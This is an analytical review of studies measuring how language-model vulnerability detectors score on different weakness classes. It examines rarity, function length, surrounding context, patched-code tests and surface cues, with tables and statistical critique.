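Rarity doesn't explain why detectors do badly on some classes, because the rare classes don't score lowest. Li and colleagues list command injection (CWE-77) among the classes with few examples, but the TitanVul model scored 93% on it, the same as on SQL injection. Its lowest score was 58%, on use after free (CWE-416). Sampling error can't account for the difference, since the exact confidence intervals are 86–97% for command injection and 48–68% for use after free. Use after free isn't especially rare either. Lopes and colleagues had no trouble assembling 100 real samples of it in C and C++, almost five times the number of hard-coded credential samples in all seven merged datasets.

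A model can probably learn more about command injection than the number of examples with that exact label suggests, because it can also learn from examples of closely related classes. These include operating system command injection (CWE-78), code injection and SQL injection. In all of them, the program builds a command from outside input, so much of what a model learns about one applies to the others. Flaws that depend on the order in which a program releases and uses memory have fewer closely related classes.

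The low score on use after free can't be due to a release hidden in another function, because BenchVul contains only flaws that are visible within one function. These small models seem to have trouble following the order of operations even when the input includes all the relevant lines.

Synthetic test samples could still distort the comparison. For hard-coded credentials, at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable test samples must be synthetic, because the merged data had only 21 real ones. If the test used any of those 21, they were unavailable for training, so the model learned the class from even fewer. Li and colleagues don't give the synthetic share for command injection. If Claude wrote most of those samples and made the vulnerabilities obvious, the 93% result would be weak evidence of how well the model detects real command injection.

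In the revised results, the TitanVul model scored 78.5% on synthetic samples, almost 10 points less than on real ones, which doesn't suggest that synthetic samples are easier in general. But Li and colleagues created synthetic samples only for classes that lacked real ones, so the synthetic part of the test consists of the rarer classes. The lower score could mean that rare classes are harder to learn, that Claude's examples are more difficult, or that its examples look unfamiliar to a model trained on real code. Separate scores for real and synthetic samples of the same class would help distinguish these explanations.

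PrimeVul and DiverseVul contain only C and C++ code, and models trained on them give mixed evidence about whether a model can learn a class it has hardly seen. The model trained on PrimeVul scored 48% on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a web server send requests on their behalf, as one would expect if it can't. But the model trained on DiverseVul did best on incorrect authorization (CWE-863), at 71%, although that flaw is more typical of web applications.

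Rarity therefore seems to make some classes harder to detect, such as hard-coded credentials, but it is a poor predictor of which classes will be hardest. A more direct experiment would train the same model on 20, 200 and 2,000 examples of one class, then repeat this for several other classes. If use after free needed many more examples than command injection to reach the same accuracy, the gap would measure how much harder it is to learn, regardless of how rare it is.

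### From small models to general ones

These results come from fine-tuned models far smaller than the ones people now use for security review. The unpublished training data of general models can also include advisories, tutorials and CWE documentation, so it may cover a class well even if that class is rare in research datasets.

The synthetic data is a sign that the number of samples in public datasets is a poor guide to how much a model has learned about a vulnerability class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote at least 129 vulnerable samples with hard-coded credentials for training and testing, while seven research datasets together contained 21. The model must have learned some of what it used to write them from other sources.

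An experiment from July 2026 shows more directly how fine-tuning data and general knowledge can diverge. In *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, name the weakness in Python code. They scored each answer with a penalty that grows with its distance from the correct class in MITRE's hierarchy. The test set had 342 samples, 54% of them SQL injection. The training set had 121 samples spread over 69 classes, and only two samples were SQL injection.

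Without further training, the model's total penalty was 753. When Adnan and colleagues trained a classifier on top of it with the 121 samples, the penalty rose to between 2,124 and 3,063, depending on the setup. The same kind of classifier had done better than the original model on a test drawn from its own training dataset. The original model had evidently learned to recognize SQL injection in its general training, and supervised training on two examples made it less able to apply what it had learned. Part of the higher penalty came from the classifier's design, which limited its answers to classes in the training set.

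Reinforcement learning avoided this loss. The model wrote its own answers and received a higher reward the closer they came to the right class. With the same small dataset, the penalty fell to 691. The best setup used more data and reached 543, 27.9% below the original, but Adnan and colleagues chose it by its test score.

They also tried to reduce class imbalance by limiting the extra training data to 31 examples per class. The penalty was 614 with the limit and 660 without it. Each figure comes from one training run, and the original model's score varied between runs by about as much as the gap between these two figures, so this is only weak evidence that balancing helped.

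The number of labeled examples in public datasets is therefore a poor guide to which classes a general model will miss. A class's rarity in the model's own training data could still matter, especially for flaws people seldom write about.

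## Experiments with code length and surrounding code

Weakness classes also differ in how much code surrounds the flaw and how much of that code a reviewer needs. Researchers have therefore tested whether detection changes with code length and whether models do better when given more of the program.

### How length can affect a verdict

Older detectors ignore any code past a fixed number of tokens. The limit is 512 for CodeBERT and the detectors built on it, such as LineVul, and 1,024 for UniXcoder. If the only flaw in a 900-token function is a missing size check at token 700, a model with a 512-token limit receives the same text for the vulnerable and repaired versions, so it can't judge both correctly. If both versions are in the training data, the same input appears with opposite labels.

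Truncation can make one vulnerability class look harder to detect than another. Suppose a detector flags 80% of vulnerable functions when the flaw is within its input limit and 20% when the flaw is cut off. If 10% of the flaws in one class are cut off, recall on that class is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If half of the flaws in another class are cut off, recall on that class is 50%, even though the detector performs equally well on both classes when the flaw is within the limit.

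*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's unpaired data average about 1,500 tokens. A 512-token limit would cut off two-thirds of a function of that length. A few very long functions, the longest with more than 276,000 tokens, raise the average. General-purpose models now accept inputs long enough for almost any single function, so truncation matters mainly when interpreting the scores of older detectors.

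A model can also overlook a flaw in a long input that fits within its limit, because more irrelevant code surrounds the few lines that matter. Yu and colleagues split vulnerable samples into blocks at blank lines and counted the blocks that the security fix had changed. The share of changed blocks was 25% in BigVul, 13% in PreciseBugs (whose samples average over 19,000 tokens) and 7% in ReposVul (which collects code from whole repositories).

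Their own detector nevertheless kept about the same accuracy on longer samples. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the detector judged 94% of PrimeVul's pairs correctly while no other system in the comparison exceeded 13%. A lead that large suggests the detector may have learned a pattern in the data other than the flaws.

A function's length can itself be a clue to whether it is vulnerable. In BigVul's training data, vulnerable functions average 720 tokens and sound ones 256. In PrimeVul's unpaired data, the averages are 1,508 and 342. The link is partly real, because longer functions offer more places for a mistake, but it doesn't show whether a particular long function is vulnerable. A detector that relies on length will tend to miss flaws in short functions, and so do worse on classes that mostly occur in them. Yu and colleagues left both datasets out of their training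 data for this reason. The difference in length almost disappears in patched pairs, where PrimeVul's functions average 1,491 tokens before the fix and 1,528 after it.

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the order of the words, and its scores on Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul were comparable to those of the best published detectors. The word counts add up to roughly the length of the function, so the classifier could use length as well as vocabulary.

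### Length, position and class in one test

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) tested six general-purpose models on C, C++ and Java functions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B. The study sorted the functions into four length bands, from under 30 lines to 90 lines or more, and drew 100 vulnerable and 100 non-vulnerable functions for each band. Because of this even split, length alone gave little indication of whether a function was vulnerable.

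The models had higher F1 scores on longer functions in C and C++. The flaw's position within the function made no visible difference, whether measured by the first changed line, the last or the average. Java had the highest average F1 (0.680), followed by C++ (0.661) and C (0.648). In another test, on BigVul, the same models did better on C than on C++, so the ranking of the languages depends on the dataset.

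Wu and colleagues suggest that longer functions give the models more context or more explicit signs of a flaw. However, the models' averages are all close to 0.667, the F1 for flagging everything in balanced data. For a detector that can't tell vulnerable code from sound code and flags a share q of both,

F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

so its F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.62 if it flags 80% of the functions instead of half. The models may simply have flagged long functions more often. False positive rates for each length band would settle this, but Wu and colleagues report only F1.

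The high flag rate also affects the results by class. The table shows average recall, with the number of vulnerable functions in parentheses.

| Category | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | – | – | 91% (47) |
| Resource management | 91% (33) | 89% (31) | 88% (39) |
| Numeric errors | 89% (35) | 87% (52) | – |
| Injection and similar flaws | – | – | 88% (79) |
| Data validation | 87% (29) | 86% (30) | – |
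| Memory buffer errors | 86% (113) | 85% (122) | – |
| Pointer issues, including use after free | 79% (60) | 86% (44) | – |

The models flagged most functions, whether or not they were vulnerable. In Java, recall near 88% with an F1 of 0.680 implies that they flagged about 72% of the sound functions. In C, the corresponding figure is about 78%. Authorization has the highest recall in Java, at 91%, although missing authorization should be among the hardest classes to find. Given how much sound code the models flagged, this recall doesn't show that they noticed missing checks.

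Only C shows a statistically significant difference between categories (p = 0.0006), and its significance is overstated. The published effect size implies that Wu and colleagues treated 1,620 verdicts as independent, although these came from six models judging the same 270 functions. If the models had always agreed, the p-value would be about 0.5. The correct value is somewhere between the two.

Wu and colleagues analyzed length and class separately, so it remains unclear whether length explains the gap between pointer issues and resource management. Finding out would require comparing the categories on code of similar length.

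Truncation can't fully explain the differences between classes. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, from February 2026, used only functions of up to 1,024 tokens, which fit within UniXcoder's limit. On TitanVul, UniXcoder still classified 78% of the samples for out-of-bounds writes correctly but only 57% of those for general memory buffer errors (CWE-119), with over 200 samples of each. An out-of-bounds write is a kind of memory buffer error, so the gap may depend more on where the samples came from than on the kind of flaw.

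### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Giving a model too little code can be as much of a problem as giving it too much. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* uses a bug in the database MariaDB (CVE-2021-46666) to show that the code of a vulnerable function may contain no sign of the flaw. The function, `const_item`, consisted of a single statement, `return true`. As a result, the query optimizer sometimes treated an expression as constant when it wasn't, which could crash the server.

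Risse and colleagues found that none of 151 confirmed vulnerable functions could be judged from their own code alone. Most of the missing information was in other functions or in the arguments that callers passed. Between 2% and 10% of the cases depended instead on global variables or macros, and up to 3% on type declarations. In the image library JasPer, for example, a buffer was too small only if the program had been compiled without a certain option. Safe functions are also hard to judge from their own code, since many would be vulnerable if another part of the program called them differently.

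Risse and colleagues asked only whether a reader could be certain that a function was vulnerable, which is impossible if the calling code could make it safe. A reader can still make a good guess, as Creed did for 39 of Liu and Böhme's 50 vulnerabilities. The functions that Risse and colleagues examined also came from datasets dominated by C and C++, so their result provides little evidence about web flaws.

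If a function doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable, a stronger model should do little better than a weaker one. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) notes that on two paired tests, JitVul and PairVul, the leading models scored within four to six points of open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Missing context would explain the small gap, but so would a habit the models share, such as giving both versions of a function the same verdict.

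Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers published from 2020 to 2024 and found that 88% tested detectors on isolated functions despite these problems. Many published scores for individual vulnerability classes may therefore measure how well a detector guesses what the rest of the program does.

### Adding callers, callees and global variables

The simplest remedy is to add the related code to the input, but this didn't help two older models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder. When *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* added callers, called functions and global variables up to the 1,024-token limit, both models' accuracy fell slightly on all three datasets. On PrimeVul, UniXcoder's recall dropped from 69% to 56%, while CodeBERT's rose from 63% to 73% but with more false alarms. Irrelevant code can thus make a detector miss more flaws or raise more false alarms.

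The paper's own system, CPRVul, selects the context first. A program finds the related functions and variables, then GPT-4.1 summarizes what each one means for security and scores its relevance. The most relevant items go to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 also wrote the explanations used to train that model, based on the CVE description and the actual fix. At test time, CPRVul uses only the function and the selected context.

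Its accuracy on PrimeVul was 67.8%, compared with 56.7% for UniXcoder reading only the function. The table shows nine of the weakness classes. About half of the samples in each are vulnerable, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy.

| Weakness class | PrimeVul samples | UniXcoder | CPRVul | Gain (points) | TitanVul samples | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and access control (CWE-264) | 48 | 52.1% | 79.2% | +27.1 | 66 | +17.0 |
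| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 56 | 53.6% | 76.8% | +23.2 | 66 | +9.1 |
| Resource management (CWE-399) | 40 | 50.0% | 70.0% | +20.0 | 62 | +15.4 |
| Memory buffer errors (CWE-119) | 124 | 60.5% | 77.4% | +16.9 | 214 | +17.3 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | +14.3 | 70 | +15.0 |
| Double free (CWE-415) | 24 | 50.0% | 62.5% | +12.5 | 29 | −6.9 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 58 | 46.6% | 53.4% | +6.9 | 84 | +6.8 |
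| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 116 | 62.1% | 67.2% | +5.2 | 243 | +7.0 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 86 | 59.3% | 61.6% | +2.3 | 226 | +3.5 |

If some classes are hard because the relevant lines are far apart, context should help most with access control, use after free and race conditions. Access control did gain the most on PrimeVul, but use after free gained only 7 points on each dataset, and race conditions gained only 7 on TitanVul. The paper attributes the poor result on double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, to the need to track the order of events along many possible paths, and seeing the relevant functions doesn't provide that order.

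However, these gains don't isolate the effect of context, because CPRVul also uses a much larger model and trains it to explain its verdicts. Removing the step that summarizes and selects context lowered accuracy on PrimeVul by only 2.4 points. Removing the training on explanations lowered it by 15.2 points, to 52.5%, even though the model still had the selected context. The paper doesn't break these results down by class, so the 27-point gain on access control may come mostly from the larger model and its training.

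*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) tested models including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 on samples containing one function, several functions in one file, or code from several files. The models detected more flaws in the larger samples but were worse at recognizing that a fix had removed the flaw. This could mean that they flag larger samples as vulnerable more often. The vulnerabilities also differed at each size, with only 27 of the 593 in the single-function group, so the comparison doesn't show how adding code around the same flaw affects detection.

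### One function, one file or the whole repository

Sun and Meng compared the same flaws with different amounts of code. Their test set, RepoPairBench, contains 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from Python projects, covering CVEs from 2021 to 2025 in 48 weakness classes. Each pair comes with copies of the repository from just before and just after the fix, so the surrounding code always matches the version under review.

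They tried four set-ups. In the first, the model receives only the function. In the second, it receives the whole source file. In the third, a single agent can list, search and read files anywhere in the repository. The fourth is their own system, DREA, which uses two agents, a planner and an explorer. The planner proposes a possible vulnerability and decides what evidence it needs, and the explorer searches the repository and returns a structured summary. The agents repeat this about ten times per function. The planner can label a function vulnerable only if it describes how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation or cross a security boundary.

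The planner was DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 or GPT-5.2, and the explorer was always GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model run locally. Because of the cost, Sun and Meng ran the whole-file and single-agent set-ups only with DeepSeek. The numbers of reversed pairs in those two rows can be calculated from the other scores.

| Model | Set-up | Recall | False positive rate | Pair-correctness | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
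| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39% | 32% | 19% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Single agent | 73% | 64% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Two agents | 80% | 45% | 42% | 7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54% | 43% | 26% | 15% |
| GLM-4.7 | Two agents | 59% | 38% | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42% | 25% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two agents | 53% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

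Given only the function, all three models scored close to the 25% pair-correctness expected from random guessing. They usually called both versions safe, and GPT-5.2 did so most often, in 54 of the 100 pairs. The two-agent system turned many of these misses into correct pairs. DeepSeek's gain of 23 pairs is too large to be chance, but the other two models' gains of 8 and 9 pairs could be.

The single agent had access to the same repository as the two-agent system, yet its pair-correctness was no better than that of the whole-file set-up. It found many more flaws than the function-only set-up, but it also flagged 64% of the repaired functions. Sun and Meng attribute this to overload, since the single agent read about 442,000 tokens of mostly raw code per function, while DREA's planner read 88,000, much of it already summarized. But DREA also used a second model for the search, so the summaries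 may not be the only reason it did better.

### Scores by class from five to thirteen pairs

Sun and Meng report that DREA does best on data-flow weaknesses and worst on flaws where a protection is missing. The table converts their percentages into numbers of pairs.

| Weakness class | Pairs | Pair-correctness | Correct pairs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 7 | 71.4% | 5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
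| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 13 | 69.2% | 9 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 7 | 42.9–57.1% | 3–4 | Range of all three |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 7 | 14.3–28.6% | 1–2 | Range of all three |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 5, judging by the percentages | 0–20% | 0–1 | Range of all three |

The direction of the gap matches the argument that models can follow data from source to sink more easily than they can notice a missing check, but the numbers are too small to establish it. DeepSeek judged 14 of the 20 pairs in the top two classes correctly. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 12% of the time if it got one of the five access-control pairs right, and 1% of the time if it got none right.

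The results also can't show whether context narrows the gap between classes, because Sun and Meng give class scores only for the two-agent system. Class scores for the function-only set-up would show whether repository access improved detection of access control flaws more than detection of code injection. The flaw in Invenio's `publish` method suggests that it could, since the best evidence of that flaw was in the sibling methods.

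### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A model can correctly flag a function as vulnerable but identify something harmless as the flaw. To measure this, Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare the explanation in each correct report of a vulnerable function with the CVE description and the fix. The explanation had to match the type of flaw, the relevant code, the root cause and the way an attacker could exploit it. Two security researchers checked 50 of these judgments, and one agreed with GPT-4.1 on 96% of them and the other on 94%.

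| Model | Set-up | Vulnerable functions flagged | For the right reason | Share with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Two agents | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | Two agents | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two agents | 53 | 36 | 32% |

Across the six combinations, 26% to 55% of the correct verdicts had a wrong explanation. With two agents, DeepSeek flagged 27 more vulnerable functions than GPT-5.2, but each model correctly explained 36 flaws. DeepSeek's higher recall therefore came entirely from reports that would have sent a developer looking for the wrong problem.

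This count is strict, because a model that finds a different, real flaw in the same function gets no credit. Some of the wrong reasons may therefore be useful findings. But Sun and Meng found that the wrong reasons often cited insufficient input validation, whatever the actual flaw. Someone who reads that about a function without an ownership check might add a check on the identifier's format and leave the function vulnerable. Flagging code for this reason also raises recall in every class without showing that the model can recognize the actual flaws.

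### Reasoning or access to code

Sun and Meng conclude that the quality of models' reasoning about security now limits detection more than access to code does. One reason they give is that longer searches didn't lead to better verdicts. The two agents used an average of 1.7 million tokens on the vulnerable functions that DeepSeek missed and 1.2 million on those it found, with almost the same number of searches. Sun and Meng also note that wrong explanations remained common even with the whole repository available, and that GPT-5.2 had the fewest in both set-ups. The drop in CPRVul's accuracy without training on explanations is consistent with their conclusion.

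The token counts are weak evidence for this conclusion. A hard case takes longer to investigate, and a long search may fail because the model never found the decisive file, however much code it read. DREA's explorer was a small model that sometimes made faulty tool calls, and the planner depended on its summaries. When the planner missed a flaw, the cause may have been poor reasoning or incomplete evidence.

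Being able to open every file helped DeepSeek, whose pair-correctness more than doubled with the two-agent system. But the single agent had the same access and scored only 24%, so a model must also find the relevant code, keep track of it and draw the right conclusion.

For access control, the experiment also doesn't separate poor reasoning from an unwritten access rule, which no amount of searching would supply.

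A direct test would give the model the decisive lines from other files, chosen by someone who knows the flaw, and any access rule that the code doesn't state. If the model still gave the wrong verdict or reason, the obstacle would be its reasoning. If it got both right, the obstacle would be finding those lines or not knowing the rule. Comparing the results by vulnerability class would show whether the obstacle is the same for cross-site scripting as for access control.

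GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are about a year older than the strongest models of December 2026. If Sun and Meng are right about reasoning, these models' scores should be going out of date quickly, since a model that reasons better could get more useful information from the same repository. A missing access rule would still be a problem for newer models.

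## Tests with patched and rewritten code

A model can reach a correct verdict by recognizing the flaw or by reacting to a surface cue, such as a name, function call or code pattern that often accompanies a flaw but doesn't make the code vulnerable. Researchers try to tell which happened by changing the code. A model that recognized the flaw should change its verdict when they repair the flaw and leave everything else alone, and keep its verdict when they change only names or layout.

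One extra line repairs the buffer overflow in the `strcpy` example:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The patched function still calls `strcpy`, so a detector that reacts to `strcpy` will flag both versions. Renaming `buf` in the original function does not change the overflow.

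Each test is easy to pass without understanding the code. For example, a detector that flags everything gives the same verdict after a variable is renamed. Failing on patched code doesn't prove that a detector relies on surface cues, because the decisive code may be in another function, the label may be wrong, or the patched version may contain a second flaw.

*Beyond True or False* (2026) does not count a report on patched code as a false alarm if it raises a different, reasonable concern. Even so, the reasoning was correct for both versions of the same code in fewer than 30% of the model responses. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning.

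Both problems have existed since chatbots were first used for this task. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, found that most models of the time often misclassified patched code as vulnerable. Small edits to the code led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4.

### Fine-tuned models and patched code

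Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* whether fine-tuning teaches a model to recognize flaws or only the kind of function that tends to have them. They call the second outcome the Semantic Trap. They took about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes and built two datasets. One combines these functions with 19,418 patched versions, and the other combines them with 19,418 unrelated, non-vulnerable functions.

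Five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on each collection. The table covers the models that were trained on the unrelated functions and taught to give only a verdict.

| Model | F1, unrelated code | False positive rate, unrelated code | F1, patched code | False positive rate, patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 22.8% | 72.7% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.9% | 21.7% | 72.9% | 94.4% |
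| Llama 3.1-8B | 83.7% | 23.7% | 72.5% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 78.2% | 30.2% | 72.4% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 82.1% | 25.1% | 72.7% | 94.8% |

The F1 scores on patched code look respectable, but flagging every function would have scored about 73%. The models flagged nearly every patched function.

But 94–95% is probably too high an estimate for unfamiliar code. Both collections contain the same vulnerable functions, yet Qwen3-8B's recall was 84% in the test with unrelated code and 97% in the test with patches. Huang and colleagues split each collection into training and test data in a 9:1 ratio. If they made the two splits independently, the model had already trained on about 90% of the vulnerable functions in the patch test, labeled as vulnerable. If it recognized 99% of those and 84% of the rest, its recall would be 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 84% = 97.5%, close to the observed 97%.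 Memorizing those functions would also make the model likely to flag their patched versions, which are nearly identical.

Models trained on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and tested on held-out pairs avoid this problem, but they still did badly. They flagged 57–78% of the vulnerable functions and 46–68% of the patched ones. Their accuracy was 56–58%, about the same as the 57% that flagging every function would have given.

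Huang and colleagues also trained versions of each model to explain their verdicts, using explanations by GPT-5.4, which was given the right answers. After training on unrelated code, these versions flagged only 40–65% of the patched functions, but they also found fewer flaws, with recall of 46–69%. Their recall exceeded their false positive rate by 3 to 6 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the models without explanations. Training with explanations therefore made the models less likely to flag code, but only slightly better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from patched ones.

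When only names, comments or layout changed, F1 fell by about one point at most for the versions that produced explanations with their verdicts, compared with 3.9 to 7.2 points for the other versions. The smaller drop may be partly because their scores were already lower and had less room to fall.

### Similar pairs and different pairs

Some patches change one character and others rewrite half the function. Huang and colleagues measured the similarity of the two versions with CodeBLEU, a score that compares their wording, syntax and data flow and reaches 1 for identical code. For this experiment they retrained the models on strictly matched pairs, so recall minus the false positive rate again equals the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without explanations:

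| Similarity of the two versions | Functions tested | Recall | False positive rate | Correct minus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 1,426 | 47.0% | 39.4% | 7.6 points |
| 0.90–0.95 | 694 | 47.6% | 32.9% | 14.7 points |
| 0.85–0.90 | 566 | 54.1% | 38.5% | 15.5 points |
| 0.80–0.85 | 338 | 56.2% | 34.9% | 21.3 points |
| 0.75–0.80 | 248 | 61.3% | 33.1% | 28.2 points |

The other four models showed the same pattern, with margins of 2–9 points on the most similar pairs and 17–27 points on the least similar. The link is weak for individual functions, with correlations below 0.1 in absolute value, since even on the least similar pairs Qwen3-8B was right only 64% of the time.

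Smaller changes are harder to judge, even for a human expert, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The trend could therefore come from a model that reacts to how different the code looks or from one that understands flaws imperfectly. The versions with explanations show no clear trend, but they did so poorly on all the pairs that one would be hard to see.

The size of the typical patch could also affect how well models score on each weakness class. Fixing an out-of-bounds access sometimes only requires changing `<=` to `<`, while a fix for path traversal often adds a block of code that checks the file's location. A model that notices large changes would seem better at path traversal. Huang and colleagues give no scores by class, so their data doesn't show how much this matters.

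Among models that explain their answers, false alarms more often involved errors about control flow or what a library function does. Missed flaws more often involved concurrency and the lifetime of objects in memory, which accounted for 24.6% of DeepSeek-Coder's misses in one test but 10.0% of its false alarms. This suggests that race conditions and use-after-free flaws may be harder to detect, but a language model classified the errors, and the shares also depend on how common each class was in the test.

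### High recall without discrimination

In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues reported results by vulnerability class in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They tested Qwen3-8B on all 2,740 Java programs in the OWASP Benchmark, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are not. The model saw only the code, without the scanner alerts and paths that Iranmanesh and colleagues supplied.

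The researchers tested the model as released and after fine-tuning on about 3,100 short artificial C and C++ samples. They then gave the fine-tuned model the same Java programs as syntax trees, the nested structures that compilers build from source code. For example, `new Random()` becomes a node for creating an object, with the type `Random` inside it. The tree keeps names and text strings, but it is about four times as long as the code and looks nothing like what the model trained on.

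| Weakness class | Recall, not fine-tuned | False positive rate, not fine-tuned | Recall, fine-tuned | False positive rate, fine-tuned | False positive rate, fine-tuned, syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | 61% | 61% | 94% | 77% | 24% |
| XPath injection (CWE-643) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Insecure cookie (CWE-614) | 8% | 0% | 97% | 81% | 39% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 98% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 53% |
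| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 88% | 77% | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| Weak hash (CWE-328) | 90% | 69% | 96% | 94% | 68% |
| Trust-boundary violation (CWE-501) | 25% | 26% | 93% | 88% | 65% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 80% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| LDAP injection (CWE-90) | 100% | 97% | 89% | 75% | 69% |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 89% | 53% | 81% | 60% | 71% |
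| All classes | 83% | 76% | 95% | 87% | 58% |

The released model had very high recall on injection and low recall on insecure cookies and trust-boundary violations. But it also flagged 99% of the sound SQL programs, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a SQL program was vulnerable. Recall clearly exceeded the false positive rate only for weak cryptography (by 36 points), weak hashes (21) and cross-site scripting (12). Weak cryptography therefore ranks below SQL injection by recall, but above it by how well the model told vulnerable code from sound code.

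A detector that relies on surface cues might flag every program that builds a database query. In a test of SQL injection, nearly all programs do, whether vulnerable or sound, so its recall and false positive rate would both be close to 100%. A cookie that lacks a security setting has no such obvious cue, and the model flagged almost none of the programs with this flaw. Across the 11 classes, recall and false positive rate have a correlation of 0.94, so most of the difference in recall reflects how readily the model flags each kind of program.

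Fine-tuning can also raise recall by making a model more willing to flag code in general. The training data contained no insecure cookies or trust-boundary violations, yet the model's recall rose from 8% to 97% on the first and from 25% to 93% on the second. Its false alarm rates rose too, by 81 and 63 percentage points. With about 70,700 training samples, the model flagged every program in the benchmark, yet its F1 was 68.1%, slightly higher than the 65.3% it had before any fine-tuning.

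By this reasoning, missing authorization checks should be especially hard for a detector that depends on cues, because the code may contain no cue. The detector could still achieve high recall by flagging every function that handles payments or user accounts. Chen and colleagues could not test this because the OWASP Benchmark does not include this class.

### What the syntax trees change

When the fine-tuned model read trees, its false positive rate for weak randomness fell from 0.771 to 0.244, the largest drop of any class. A program has this weakness when it uses predictable numbers where it needs ones an attacker can't guess. A vulnerable Java program can look much like a safe one, because `Random` is predictable and `SecureRandom` is not.

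Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to react to names and phrases typical of vulnerable C and C++ code, and that the tree disrupted those reactions. They repeated the test on Python programs and got similar results. The false positive rate for weak randomness was 5.2% before fine-tuning, 56.2% after it, and 5.2% again when the fine-tuned model was given trees. The model evidently still had the ability to recognize safe random numbers, but the fine-tuning overrode it when the input was ordinary code.

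Trees don't solve the problem, however, because their main effect was to make the model flag less. Over all classes, the false positive rate fell by 28 points, but recall also fell, from 95% to 72%, so the margin between them rose only from 8 to 14 points. The class figures for trees cover only false alarms, so they don't show how many real cases of weak randomness the model stopped finding. Without the fine-tuning, trees made the results worse, and the released model flagged 99.9% of the sound programs in that form. A model fine-tuned on trees flagged 99.5%, presumably because it had learned new cues from the trees.

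The differences between classes are weaker evidence for surface cues than Chen and colleagues suggest. They sort the classes by how far the false positive rate fell and then describe the top group as the most dependent on wording, which is partly circular. XPath injection and SQL injection work in much the same way, but the false positive rate fell by 45 points for XPath injection and 14 for SQL injection, though the XPath figure is based on only 20 sound programs. Chen and colleagues also measured how many words the C and C++ training data shared with the test programs, and this overlap explained about 1% of the variation between classes.

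Better evidence comes from within a single class, weak cryptography. The benchmark counts the encryption modes AES/GCM and AES/CCM as safe, and 40 of its sound programs use GCM and 26 use CCM. The fine-tuned model flagged 4 of the GCM programs and 25 of the CCM programs. Before fine-tuning it had flagged 8 and 22, so most of this difference came from its general training. GCM is much more common than CCM, and the model seems to have learned to associate the name with safe code without learning what makes a mode safe.

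This case also explains why weak cryptography was the only class where trees raised the false positive rate. With trees, the model flagged 19 of the 40 GCM programs. It had been using a surface cue to classify them correctly, and trees disrupted that cue along with the harmful ones. A three-letter name can therefore make one sample easier for a model than another of the same class.

### Edits that keep the meaning

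The models in these two experiments are small. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models in their December 2025 paper, using 200 C and 200 C++ functions from BigVul, half of them vulnerable. They edited the functions in several ways that didn't change their behavior, then compared the models' accuracy before and after.

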